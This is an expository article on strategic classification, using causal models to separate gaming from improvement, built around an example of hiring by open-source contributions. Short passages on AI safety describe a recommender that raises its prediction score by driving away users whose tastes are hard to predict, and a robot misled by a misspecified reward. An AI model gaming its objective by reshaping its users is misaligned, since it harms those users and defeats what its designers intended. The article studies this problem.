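# Strategic Classification and Feedback Loops: Causal Models in Fairness Research and AI Safety

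## Decision rules that people respond to, and the causal terms needed to describe them

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning that studies decision rules whose subjects can change the features the rule uses. A decision rule, or classifier, maps a person's recorded features to a score or a decision, as a bank's credit score or a university's admission formula does. Ordinary machine learning fits such a rule to past cases and assumes that future cases will come from the same population. That assumption can fail when people know something about the rule and change their features to benefit from it. Related work in AI safety studies learning systems that can score better by changing their own data or users. Both concern feedback loops, in which a system's outputs change the data later used to train or evaluate it.

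*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) uses the running example of a software company that filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, because people with many contributions in its records tend to be good engineers. Applicants notice, and some polish their résumés while others put more hours into open source. Game theory addresses how applicants will respond, but how their response affects their skill is a causal question that may not be answerable from the company's records.

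### The game between institution and applicant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015; conference version 2016) provides the standard model. Its opening example is school admission. The number of books in a family's home correlates strongly with a child's success at school, but books are cheap, and parents who know that a school counts them can buy books nobody reads. The paper treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation from financial policy that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Institutions often respond by keeping their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues think secrecy is a weak defence because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions, so they ask how well an institution can do with a public rule.

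Their game has two moves. The institution (the paper's name for it is "Jury") publishes a rule f that gives every possible profile of features either +1, accept, or −1, reject. Each person ("Contestant") then compares the profiles they could adopt. A cost function c(x, y) gives the price of moving from profile x to profile y, and the person picks the best response, the profile with the highest benefit after cost:

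Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

On this scale, going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) is worth 2. A rejected person therefore moves only if some accepted profile costs less than 2 to reach, and an accepted person does not move. The institution's payoff is the probability that its decision on the new profile, f(Δ(x)), matches the correct decision for the original one, h(x). Because the institution commits first and knows the costs, it can work out everyone's response in advance and choose f accordingly. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

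An invented example shows why the threshold has to move. Suppose 100 applicants have from 1 to 100 contributions, one applicant at each number, and the company wants to accept those with more than 40. Acceptance is worth 2 to an applicant, and each extra contribution costs 0.1. If the company publishes the rule "41 or more", everyone with 22 to 40 contributions adds enough to reach 41, because doing so costs less than 2. The company then accepts 19 people it did not want, and twenty applicants report exactly 41 contributions, though only one of them started there. Suppose it publishes "60 or more" instead. An applicant with 40 would gain nothing by reaching 60, since the extra contributions would cost exactly 2, and so stays at 40. Applicants with 41 to 59 move up to 60, and the company accepts exactly the 60 people it wanted.

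Those 19 applicants between 41 and 59 incurred a cost to be accepted, though they would have been accepted without it if nobody had responded to the rule. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) weighs this cost against the institution's gain in accuracy. The paper also proves that the direction in which the threshold moved is general. In its version of the game, the institution accepts people whose probability of a good outcome exceeds a threshold, and reaching a higher probability always costs more. The best threshold is 0.5 if nobody responds to the rule, and it is never lower than that when people best-respond.

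The one-feature example extends to separable cost functions, which Hardt and colleagues concentrate on. In the simplest of these, each profile y has a value g(y), and moving to a new profile costs the increase in g, or nothing if g falls. Everyone who moves chooses the accepted profile with the lowest g. Two rules that share this lowest value therefore accept the same people, so the institution loses nothing by publishing a threshold s on g. It then accepts everyone whose original profile has g above s − 2. To learn the rule, the institution takes labelled examples, computes for each candidate s the errors that would remain after people respond, and keeps the s with the fewest. This stays fast even where learning the true classification would be computationally hard. Hardt and colleagues tried the approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier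 even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was well off and there was only a little gaming.

Much of this tractability comes from assuming separable costs. For general cost functions, the same paper proves that getting close to the institution's best payoff is NP-hard, even if the institution knows every person's correct label. This means that no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is wrong. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, under separable costs, moving between any two profiles must be free in at least one direction. An applicant with a master's degree and ten contributions could become one with no degree and two hundred contributions at no cost, or the other way round. The paper calls this unrealistic and works with a wider family of costs. Despite this criticism, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative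 Prediction* (2026) still uses the 2016 game as the definition of strategic classification and, because the global optimum is computationally intractable, defines a local one.

The game also depends on strong assumptions. Podimata's March 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, lists the usual ones: people know the rule in full, the institution knows their costs and what acceptance is worth to them, and people respond optimally. Podimata grants that people seldom have full information about real rules. Milli and colleagues likewise doubt that anyone plays an exact best response. Miller and colleagues' main results hold even if people capture only some fixed fraction of the best available payoff.

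The assumption that matters more for the hiring case is that the institution's payoff compares its decision with the correct decision for the person's *original* features. If an applicant with 30 contributions spends a year on open source, reaches 60 and becomes a good engineer in the process, accepting her still counts as an error. Whether that is fair to her depends on whether contributing makes people better engineers, which the game does not model.

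### Two causal stories that fit the same records

Miller and colleagues use structural causal models for this purpose. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term for everything the model leaves out. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a causal graph. In the hiring case, let X be open-source contributions and Y be programming skill, which is the target variable, the quality the company cares about. The arrow runs from X to Y if writing open-source code teaches people to program, and from Y to X if skilled programmers are the ones who find contributing easy and enjoyable.

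Put both variables on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the company's records show a correlation of 0.6. Two models reproduce this exactly:

- Contributions cause skill: X is random, and Y = 0.6·X + noise.
- Skill causes contributions: Y is random, and X = 0.6·Y + noise.

With normally distributed variables, and noise of standard deviation 0.8 in both, the two models generate the same joint distribution of X and Y, down to the last detail. More records would not help the company choose between them. This is one instance of a general recipe in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014), which converts any linear model of this kind into its reverse. Nor does the trouble lie with bell curves. *Entropic Causal Inference* (2016) proves that for any two variables with finitely many values, whatever their joint distribution, a causal model exists in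 each direction that fits it. To break the tie the company needs either an experiment or an assumption about the form of the equations. (A third story fits too: a good university course might cause both the skill and the contributions, with no arrow between them.)

The models predict different results when someone intervenes. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged, so it can change the variable's effects but not its causes. If the company paid randomly chosen people to raise their contributions to X = 2, their average skill would rise to 1.2 in the model where contributions cause skill, but stay at 0 in the model where skill causes contributions.

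A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had for the same individual if another variable had been different. For example, we can ask what skill an applicant with X = 1 and Y = 1 would have had with X = 2. Under the model in which contributions cause skill, we compute this in three steps. We first infer her noise term, the part of her skill that contributions do not explain, which is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. We then set X to 2 while keeping the noise fixed. Finally, we recompute her skill, which would have been 0.6·2 + 0.4 = 1.6. Under the reverse model, her skill does not depend on X, so it would still have been 1. The company cannot do this calculation for a new applicant because it has not seen her skill. It knows only her features x before she adapted, so it has to average over the noise values compatible with them. Miller and colleagues define a person's quality after adaptation in this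 way, given the features she started with.

| What the company wants to know | If contributions cause skill | If skill causes contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill of people who have X = 2 unprompted | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Average skill of random people it moves to X = 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Average skill of applicants who were at X = 1 and raised it to 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A filter fitted to the old records uses the top row for everyone. If skill causes contributions, its predictions for applicants who have moved from 1 to 2 are too high by 0.6 on average. The company has then rewarded gaming, which is adaptation that changes the decision but not the target variable. If contributions cause skill, the filter is right about these applicants even though they responded to it, and the company has encouraged improvement. Contributions are then called a causal feature, because changing them changes the target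 variable.

### Three loops through one filter

The applicants' response is only one of the ways the hiring filter can change the data it is later applied to. In this case, people see what the filter rewards and choose to change their features accordingly.

Decisions also change people's circumstances, even when nobody tries to influence the filter. Someone the company hires gets two years of paid practice and becomes a better engineer. Someone it rejects may take a job that involves no coding and apply again with a thinner record than he would otherwise have had. The filter's earlier decisions are therefore a cause of the skill it later predicts.

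In the remaining loop, a learning system benefits from the change it causes. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a content recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score better by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict, for instance by driving away those whose tastes are hard to guess. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change in a system's input data that its own outputs cause. Such a shift may be accidental, and it may be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. The paper's concern is with training methods that favour systems for causing such shifts when the designers only wanted better predictions. A hiring filter could develop the same problem if the company kept retraining it for accuracy over several seasons of applicants.

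The loops can operate at the same time, and the raw records are not enough to tell them apart. If contributions among applicants rise from one year to the next, people may be padding their profiles, or the company's former employees may be applying elsewhere with habits they picked up on the job. Causal graphs can represent these loops with one adjustment. The graphs Miller and colleagues use contain no cycles, so drawing a loop requires a separate copy of each variable for each year, with this year's decision pointing to next year's features.

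### Who studies what

Research on fairness and related topics has mostly dealt with the scores that institutions give people and whom those scores harm. AI safety research has mostly studied systems that do well on a measured objective in ways their designers did not intend. Researchers in the two fields seldom write together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Beck Miller (2025) used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics or a mixture, and found that 83.1 percent of co-author links stayed within one community. This figure depends on the keyword labels. Among authors with at least two papers in the set, 51 percent had used keywords from both sides, so by that measure many people work in both fields even if their collaborations do not cross between them.

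Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan have worked on both strategic classification and AI safety. With Miller and Hardt, they wrote the paper on the social cost of strategic classification. A year earlier, they wrote a safety paper, *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), with Hadfield-Menell and others. In its example, a designer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target over grass and dirt. The function works well there, but it contains nothing useful about lava, and the robot drives into lava when it encounters it. *Inverse Reward Design* proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the settings she had in mind, and be cautious elsewhere.

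The reward function and the count of open-source contributions are both stand-ins that someone checked under one set of conditions and then relied on under another. The conditions change for different reasons, though. The robot comes upon lava that was already there, whereas the applicants change because of the filter. Miller and colleagues distinguish their causal framework, which concerns the incentives a rule creates for the people it judges, from a 2019 paper by Tom Everitt and others on the decision maker's incentives. In AI safety, Krueger and colleagues take their definition of an incentive from other work by Everitt.

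## Gaming and improvement as interventions in a causal model

To find out whether its filter encourages gaming or improvement, the software company needs to know which features applicants will change and how those changes will affect their skill. Miller and colleagues model each question separately and then combine the two models.

The agent model describes behaviour using the best response from the 2016 game, in slightly different notation. An action a moves a person from features x to x + a at a cost of c(a; x), and Δ(x, f) denotes the features she ends up with under the rule f. The rule may return any number, so it can be a score as well as a verdict.

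The structural causal model contains the person's features, the target variable Y and the decision, whose equation is the decision rule. Adapting to the rule is an intervention in this model. The intervention fixes only the features that the person alters, and her other features still follow their own equations. For example, if an applicant takes a programming course and does nothing else, her score on a coding test may also rise, because the course made her a better programmer.

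### Measuring what a rule does to the target variable

Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule f causes as

I(f) = E_X E[ Y_{X := Δ(x, f)} ({X = x}) ] − E[Y]

The last term is the population's average Y before anyone responds. In the other term, the subscript marks the intervention, which replaces a person's features with the ones she adapts to, and the braces mark the condition that her original features were x. The inner average is over the noise values compatible with x, and the outer average is over the population. In their terms, f incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise.

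They also define improvement for a single starting profile, as the difference between expected Y after adapting and expected Y at x.

The formal definition of gaming is a little wider than the informal one, because a rule also counts as incentivising gaming if it makes people worse or is so strict that nobody responds. Since I(f) is an average, it can be positive even if some people lose skill.

I(f) is a counterfactual quantity because it compares the same people in two situations, only one of which occurs. Once the filter is public, the company sees applicants who have adapted to it and cannot see how good they would have been without it. Miller and colleagues compare this to estimating the effect of treatment on the treated, a standard problem in statistics. That effect is how much a treatment helped the people who took it, relative to how they would otherwise have fared. It can differ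 from the average effect on everyone, for instance when the people who choose a treatment are the ones it helps most. Here the treatment is exposure to the rule. Everyone is exposed, but how a person adapts depends on her initial features. An experiment that assigned extra contributions at random would therefore measure the effect of changes that people would not have chosen.

### A non-causal feature that makes people better

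It is tempting to skip all this and just check whether the rule uses causal features. Miller and colleagues show with a small example that this shortcut fails. The variables are

X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y, Z = Y + U_Z

where the three noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. To keep to the hiring case, let X be the time an applicant spends studying programming, Y her skill and Z her open-source contributions. Studying makes people better programmers, and better programmers contribute more. The company scores applicants on contributions alone, so f = Z. Since the arrow runs from skill to contributions, nobody becomes more skilled by adding contributions.

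An applicant can change X by a_X and Z by a_Z. The cost is half of a′Ca, which written out is

½ (C₁₁·a_X² + 2·C₁₂·a_X·a_Z + C₂₂·a_Z²)

The matrix C is symmetric, and its determinant C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² equals 1. The entry C₁₂ describes how the two changes interact. If it is negative, raising both together costs less than the sum of raising each alone. The applicant maximises a_Z minus the cost. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

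C₁₁·a_X + C₁₂·a_Z = 0 and C₁₂·a_X + C₂₂·a_Z = 1

and the solution is a_X = −C₁₂ and a_Z = C₁₁. Skill rises one for one with study, so I(f) = −C₁₂.

| Cost matrix C | How the costs interact | Change in study (X) | Change in contributions (Z) | Cost paid | Change in skill (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[2, −1], [−1, 1]] | Studying makes contributing cheaper | +1 | +2 | 1 | +1 |
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | No interaction | 0 | +1 | 0.5 | 0 |
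| [[2, 1], [1, 1]] | Studying makes contributing dearer | −1 | +2 | 1 | −1 |

Adding two units of contributions and changing nothing else would cost an applicant 2 under any of these matrices. If studying makes contributing easier, studying one unit more as well lowers her cost to 1, so she studies. If the two compete, perhaps for the same evenings, she gets the same reduction by studying one unit less. The company's rule and the causal graph are the same in every case. Miller and colleagues call the helpful kind of interaction complementarity, a term from Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 economics paper on jobs with several tasks.

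The shortcut can also fail in the other direction. Suppose skill is the amount of code a person writes plus the amount she reads, plus noise, and the company scores only writing. With the cost matrix [[5, 2], [2, 1]], applicants write one unit more and read two units less. Their skill falls by 1, even though the rule uses only a causal feature. Employers have seen something similar in practice. Miller and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Gubler, Larkin and Pierce as evidence against the plausible idea that rewarding punctuality raises productivity.

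The example also shows why the definition conditions on the features a person started with. Take an applicant with x = 0 and z = 2, in the case where studying makes contributing cheaper. Her contributions are higher than her study would suggest, so she is probably talented. With these noise terms, the best estimate of her skill lies halfway between x and z, at 1. She adapts and shows up with x = 1 and z = 4. There are now several candidate estimates of her new skill:

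- A filter fitted to the old records puts her at 2.5, halfway between 1 and 4, because people who had those features unprompted averaged 2.5.
- An experiment that moved random people to x = 1 would suggest 1, because it ignores what her earlier contributions revealed about her.
- The counterfactual calculation keeps her estimated talent, U_Y = 1, and adds the new level of study, which gives 2.

The improvement is therefore 2 − 1 = 1, matching the formula. It is the same for every applicant here because each makes the same changes whatever her starting point. In general it varies, and the company has to know both the costs and the causal model. Miller and colleagues prove that a general method for designing rules with I(f) above zero could also be used to find the direction of the arrows in a causal graph.

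The agent model simplifies the applicant's payoff by counting only the changes she makes directly, although in the causal model more study leads to more skill and so to more contributions. With no interaction between the costs, one extra unit of study would bring one extra unit of contributions, and she could add another unit by direct effort. She would gain 2 at a cost of 1, a net payoff of 1, compared with 0.5 for the response in the table. If applicants saw this, the rule would raise their skill by 1 in a case where the original model predicts no improvement. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which effort on one feature may affect others, and studies when, and how much, people put their effort into desirable features.

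### The causal model inside a "true qualification function"

Much of the earlier work on strategic classification has no explicit causal model. It assumes a function h that gives the true quality of anyone with a given profile of features, such as the correct decision h(x) in the 2016 game. Miller and colleagues point out that such a function amounts to the strongest possible causal model, Y = h(X), in which the features cause the target variable without noise.

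This is a strong assumption. It implies that two applicants with identical records are equally skilled, whereas in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6, noise accounts for 64 percent of the variation in skill. It also implies that an applicant who changes her features changes her quality to match, so one who raised her total to 60 contributions would be exactly as good as one who had 60 all along. Her new quality would be h at her new profile, with no noise to infer and no need to condition on where she started.

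Hardt and colleagues do not use h in this way, because they judge each person by h at her original profile. This adds a different causal assumption, that adapting never changes anyone's quality. Research on rules that improve people's quality, such as a 2020 paper by Haghtalab and others, cannot make this assumption and needs h to be causal.

### When people do not best-respond

The figures in the table depend on the assumption that applicants find their best response. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that this assumption is a poor basis for studying accept-or-reject rules.

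Jagadeesan and colleagues first object that some real data lack the pattern that best responses would produce. If people know the rule and respond optimally, they either move exactly to the threshold or stay where they are. In the earlier example with 100 applicants, the rule "41 or more" put twenty people at exactly 41 and left nobody between 22 and 40. They give cases with no such spike or gap. In a 2003 dataset, American credit scores run smoothly through 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans. The review site Yelp rounds restaurants' ratings to the nearest half star, which affects how many customers they get, yet earlier research found no significant jump in the number of restaurants at the rounding points.

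New York's high-school exit exams did have jumps at the pass marks, but teachers caused them by adjusting scores while grading, and the jumps disappeared after reforms in 2012. This may be the most telling case, because the predicted pattern appeared only where someone had exact control over the result. The credit data are weaker evidence because, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders may use different cutoffs and other information.

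Allowing approximate best responses, as Miller and colleagues do, does not solve the difficulty. People may then overshoot the threshold, which removes the spike, but nobody moves without reaching it, so the gap remains.

The choice of agent model also affects what an institution should do. A threshold is stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces. With one feature, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that no threshold is stable if a random share of people, however small, never respond. An institution that keeps retraining will then swing between two thresholds. The paper also shows that, among models in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody loses out when the threshold drops, exact best response leads to the highest optimal threshold, and so to the largest average cost for qualified people who want to be accepted.

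Experiments confirm that people respond imperfectly. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) gave 1,557 people in Kenya a smartphone app that recorded their phone use, and paid them if, for example, the app classified them as high earners. Their model has the same quadratic costs as the example above, and they estimated the matrix C by offering participants money to change particular behaviours. Outgoing calls and texts cost less to change than incoming ones. A rule that took these costs into account lost about 8 percent of its predictive performance when people learned how it worked, compared with 23 percent for standard rules. So a company could, with some effort, measure the costs that determine the sign of I(f). The paper's model leaves out behaviours that cause the outcome, however, so it covers gaming but not improvement.

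Jagadeesan and colleagues use the same experiment to make a different point. Participants who saw the rule's coefficients tended to move in the right direction, though their responses varied widely. Those who did not see them often moved in the wrong direction.

People also err in the same direction. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, showed 100 online participants an accurate bar chart of how much weight a college-admission system gave to each part of an application, and asked them to divide ten hours between the parts. When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 found the best division. When they were unequal, only 6 of 48 did. Most of the others put too little time into the most important part. Where there were four parts and the best choice was to spend eight hours on the most important one, the average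 shortfall was about four hours. Ebrahimi and colleagues also prove that an institution can do worse with people like these than with people who game perfectly, because qualified people may fall short of the threshold while unqualified people overshoot it.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao et al., 2026) uses prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh losses and judge small probabilities, to describe how an institution can misjudge the way people adapt. If it raises its threshold to offset adaptation that doesn't happen, it rejects qualified people unnecessarily. If people adapt more than a rational person would, its defence is too weak.

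These findings count against the particular responses in the table more than against the causal framework. The definition of I(f) works with any response, so Δ(x, f) can stand for whatever people actually do. How much the answer changes depends on the kind of error. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person best-responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule, with errors that average zero. In the example with study and contributions, these errors would make individual responses vary but leave the average improvement at −C₁₂, because the response is linear in the rule's weights. The spikes and gaps would not arise either, because the company in that example uses a score without a cutoff.

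Mistakes that applicants share do not average out. If they all fail to notice that studying makes contributing easier, they add one unit of contributions, do no extra studying, and end up no more skilled. Using the noisy model to analyze improvement also requires a causal model, because Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that a person's true label stays the same when her features change.

### Who decides what counts as gaming

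Miller and colleagues write from the decision maker's perspective, and they grant that the terms "gaming" and "improvement" also carry a moral judgement, usually the system operator's. Their example is search engine optimisation, where people dispute which ways of raising a website in search results are ethical. Operators penalise some of these methods, and consultants have to keep working out which are acceptable.

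In *When Users Control the Algorithms*, Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019) examined gaming from the users' side, collecting 8,875 tweets that mentioned Twitter's algorithm and analysing a sample. Users described influencing the algorithm to find an audience, manage a community's boundaries or resist the platform's intrusions. Some of these practices were troubling, including tactics that users aimed at one another. But Burrell and colleagues argue that users' control over an algorithm can be legitimate, and that technical definitions of gaming concentrate on harm to the classifier. They chose tweets to show the variety of these practices and make no claim about how common each one is.

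They also draw on the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky, who in 2018 distinguished gaming from other responses much as Miller and colleagues do, though without causal language. For Bambauer and Zarsky, gaming changes a proxy, such as an admission-test score, without changing what the proxy represents. They defend some gaming, since the motives behind it range from "parasitic" to "downright noble", but note that it can be unfair because some groups are less willing or able to game than others.

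In *Strategic Evaluation*, Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023) respond directly to Miller and colleagues. They argue that sorting responses into improvement and gaming focuses moral scrutiny on the person being evaluated and takes the evaluator's target as given. They add society as a third player and ask separately whether a candidate has the quality society wants, whether she has the quality the evaluator wants, and whether she passes the evaluation.

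Laufer and colleagues' main example is an elite law firm that values golf because it goes with a privileged background. Some law schools offer students golf lessons for this reason, and a participant in a programme for women at Arizona State University called golf "an access issue". Suppose a talented law student from a poor family takes the lessons, gets on well with a partner and receives an offer. She has the legal ability society cares about but not the background the firm was looking for. Laufer and colleagues think her strategy may be justified, because the criterion she got around was unjust. In their example of grade inflation, students and universities both benefit from high grades, so a model with only those two players would include nobody with a reason to object. One study of 200 American colleges and universities found that A's rose from 15 percent of letter grades in 1960 to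 43 percent in 2009.

Miller and colleagues could reply that their framework works with any target variable, so a critic of the law firm can replace the firm's Y with legal ability. This makes the disagreement explicit, but the golfer is gaming under either target, because her lessons change neither her background nor her legal ability. Hiring her is still the right decision. I(f) measures how much people change, not whether the rule judges them correctly.

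Changing the target variable also requires data on the new one, and the evaluator usually decides what is recorded. If the software company measures skill by managers' ratings, and the managers favour people like themselves, a filter could have a positive I(f) because it leads applicants to resemble the managers.

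## Why designing good incentives requires causal knowledge

With I(f), the average change that a rule f causes in the target variable, the software company can judge a filter it already has. Designing a new filter is the opposite task, because the company starts from the result it wants and has to find a rule that produces it. Miller and colleagues call this the Good Incentives Problem. The designer starts with two things:

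- the joint distribution of the features and the target variable, which is everything that an unlimited supply of old records could reveal
- a cost function, which gives the price of each change of features for each starting profile.

People's responses get them at least a fixed fraction of the best available payoff. The designer has to return a rule with I(f) above zero or, if no such rule exists, report failure. A rule that raises average skill even slightly counts as a solution, so this is easier than finding the best rule.

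### One set of records, two right answers

The designer has the records but not the causal model that produced them, and this matters even when there are only two binary variables. Suppose the company records only whether an applicant has contributed to open source (X is 1 or 0) and whether she turned out to be skilled (Y is 1 or 0). Half of the applicants have contributed. Among contributors, 80 percent are skilled, compared with 20 percent of the rest. As in the earlier hiring example, the correlation is 0.6, and the records fit both a model in which contributing causes skill and one in which skill causes contributing.

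Now suppose anyone can start or stop contributing for free, and the company gives contributors a score of 1 and everyone else 0. All applicants become contributors. If contributions cause skill, the share of skilled applicants rises from 50 to 80 percent, and I(f) is 0.3. If skill causes contributions, neither this rule nor any other would change anyone's skill, so the designer should report failure.

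The records and the costs are the same in both cases, but the right answers differ. The inputs to the Good Incentives Problem are therefore not enough to solve it, and a designer who always gets it right must know something more about the causal arrow. Miller and colleagues' main theorem extends this reasoning to causal graphs of any size.

### Using a solver to orient a causal graph

The theorem starts from a causal graph whose links are known but whose directions are not. The graph has no cycles, and its variables have bounded values. Now imagine a solver that always answers the Good Incentives Problem correctly. According to the theorem, one call to this solver per link is enough to find every direction. For a link between two variables V and W, the procedure is:

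1. Treat W as the target variable and all the other variables as features.
2. Add a copy of V as an extra feature.
3. Make changes to V free, and make any other change cost 2B, where B is the largest absolute value that any variable can take.
4. Run the solver.

A rule's score is an estimate of the target, so it cannot exceed B. Anyone who changes something other than V loses 2B and gains at most B, so people either change only V or change nothing.

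If the arrow runs from W to V, changing V has no effect on W, because a directed path from V to W would form a cycle with that arrow. Average W therefore stays the same under every rule, and the solver has to report failure.

Suppose instead that the arrow runs from V to W, and that some way of setting V raises the average of W. The recommended value of V may depend on a person's other features and initial V. Consider a rule that scores people 1 if their V equals their recommended value and 0 otherwise. Changing V carries no penalty, so the recommended move gives a payoff of 1 and any other response gives 0 or less. Even people who only roughly best-respond will make that move. Average W then rises, so a good rule exists and the solver cannot report failure. We can therefore infer the direction of the link from its answer.

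The copy is there because the rule needs to know where V started. Once a person has moved V, the original value is gone, but the copy preserves it because changing the copy costs 2B. In the hiring case, it could be the number of contributions the company had on file before it published the filter. (Formally, Miller and colleagues define the copy by an equation that sets it equal to V, so in the causal model it would move along with V. The proof works because their agent model counts only the changes that people make directly.)

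The procedure needs only one call on the hiring graph. Skill is the target, contributions are free to change, B is 1, and altering the copy costs 2. The recommended value is "contribute" for everyone, so the solver's input is the case worked out above, and it either returns a rule or reports failure.

If the graph also includes study time, with links from study to skill and from skill to contributions, the procedure needs two calls. In one, the solver must find a rule that raises *contributions* by getting people to change their skill, which takes them no effort. No company would want this, but the theorem relies on a solver that can handle it.

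### Causes that do not move the average

The proof assumed that whenever V causes W, some way of setting V raises the average of W (Assumption 4.1 in the paper). Miller and colleagues prove that this holds for additive noise models, in which each variable equals some function of its direct causes plus independent noise. The linear examples so far all have this form. The proof also requires faithfulness, a standard condition that variables are independent in the data only where the graph implies it. This rules out, for example, two causal paths that cancel exactly.

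In the two-variable case, let Y = g(X) + noise. If g were constant, X and Y would be independent, which faithfulness rules out. So g is higher at some values of X than at others. Moving everyone to the value where g is highest raises average Y, because some people started at values where g is lower.

With more variables, the best value can differ between people. Suppose that contributing to open source teaches good habits to people who have a mentor and bad habits to people who do not. A rule that uses this information can reward people with mentors for contributing and people without mentors for not contributing. In general, the designer can infer the relevant noise terms from the features and choose the best value for each person.

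The assumption can fail. Miller and colleagues give the example Y = εX, where ε is independent of X and has mean zero. Suppose ε is 1 for half of the applicants and −1 for the other half. Raising X from 1 to 2 then raises skill from 1 to 2 for the first half and lowers it from −1 to −2 for the second. X affects skill, but average skill is zero at every value of X. A rule also can't pick out the people who would gain, because their features don't reveal ε. The solver would report failure even though the causal graph has an arrow from X to Y.

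A returned rule would then still indicate the direction of a link, because no rule can raise W through a variable that does not affect it. Failure to find a rule would no longer indicate a direction. Miller and colleagues note that the theorem is easy to adapt to graphs where the assumption holds for only some links.

### Cost functions that already contain the arrows

The Good Incentives Problem takes the cost function as given. Miller and colleagues' other main result concerns a kind of cost function that several earlier papers assumed, which Milli and colleagues call outcome-monotonic. Under this assumption, improving one's outcome takes work but worsening it takes none. For example, it is harder to pay back a loan than to go bankrupt. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), by Braverman and Garg, and a 2019 paper by Khajehnejad and others make similar assumptions.

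Miller and colleagues restate the definition in causal terms. A change of features costs nothing if and only if it does not raise the person's expected quality, and a change that leads to higher expected quality costs more than one that leads to lower expected quality. Expected quality here is the same counterfactual quantity used in I(f).

Anyone who can construct such a cost function from data can also orient a causal graph, again with one call per link. For a link between V and W, the target is W and people can change only V. If the arrow runs from W to V, changing V cannot raise W, so the cost is zero everywhere. If it runs from V to W, some people can raise their expected W, and the cost is positive for them.

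A single cost function can reveal even more. Miller and colleagues consider a model with n causal features, whose effects on Y are linear and not zero, and m non-causal features. They start from a person whose features are all zero and look up the cost of raising each feature by one unit and of lowering it by one unit. These 2(n + m) queries are enough to tell which features are causal and whether each effect is positive or negative. With three invented features, the six answers might be as follows:

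| Feature | Cost of one unit more | Cost of one unit less | Effect on skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of study | Positive | 0 | Raises it |
| Hours of overtime | 0 | Positive | Lowers it |
| Open-source contributions | 0 | 0 | None |

Since bigger improvements cost more, comparing the two positive costs would also show whether study or overtime has the larger effect.

People's actual costs may not follow this pattern. In the Kenyan phone experiment, Björkegren and colleagues had to pay participants to change their calling habits, even though their model assumes that these habits have no effect on income. An outcome-monotonic cost function would assign those changes a cost of zero. Someone who inferred causes from the measured costs would conclude that making more calls raises people's income. The six queries work only if whoever wrote the cost function already used the causal model to write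 it.

The result also depends on the causal restatement. In Milli and colleagues' own definition, the cost depends on the probability of a good outcome among people with given features, and people's outcomes stay the same when they adapt. In the example with yes-or-no records, going from no contributions to some raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, so the change must have a cost whichever way the causal arrow runs. The company could build such a cost function from its records without learning the arrow's direction.

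The other two papers fit the restatement better. Khajehnejad and others make the causal assumption that the probability of a good outcome at given features stays the same when people change their features. Braverman and Garg use a function that turns a single feature into quality, so they need to assume only one causal arrow.

### What two earlier designs took as known

Miller and colleagues aim their main theorem at work that tries to encourage improvement without causal language. Two of the papers they name show what such work has to assume.

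*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models a person who divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only features that depend on these actions, and publishes a rule that turns the features into a score. Each action contributes to each feature at a certain rate.

Their example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. The teacher sees a test score and a homework score. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both scores, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score. If the grade depends on only one score, a shortcut raises it more than studying does. If the grade is the average of the two scores, an hour of study adds 2 points and an hour of either shortcut adds 1.5. With these rates, the student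 will study as long as each score has a weight between one third and two thirds.

Whether a grading scheme can get the student to study depends on whether she can earn the same scores in less time by other means. To match an hour of study on both scores, she would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is longer than the hour of study. If the shortcuts added 5 points an hour, she would need only 24 minutes of each and would have 12 minutes left over. No grading scheme that rewards higher scores could then get her to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this is the obstacle in general. If other actions cannot replace the desired ones with less effort, some linear rule will produce the desired division of effort, and it can be found efficiently.

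The evaluator has to know the rates, which Kleinberg and Raghavan call an important assumption of their model. This knowledge is causal because each rate is how much a score would rise if the student spent another hour on an action. The teacher could not infer the rates from old records alone, because the students who study most may be the ones who would have done well anyway.

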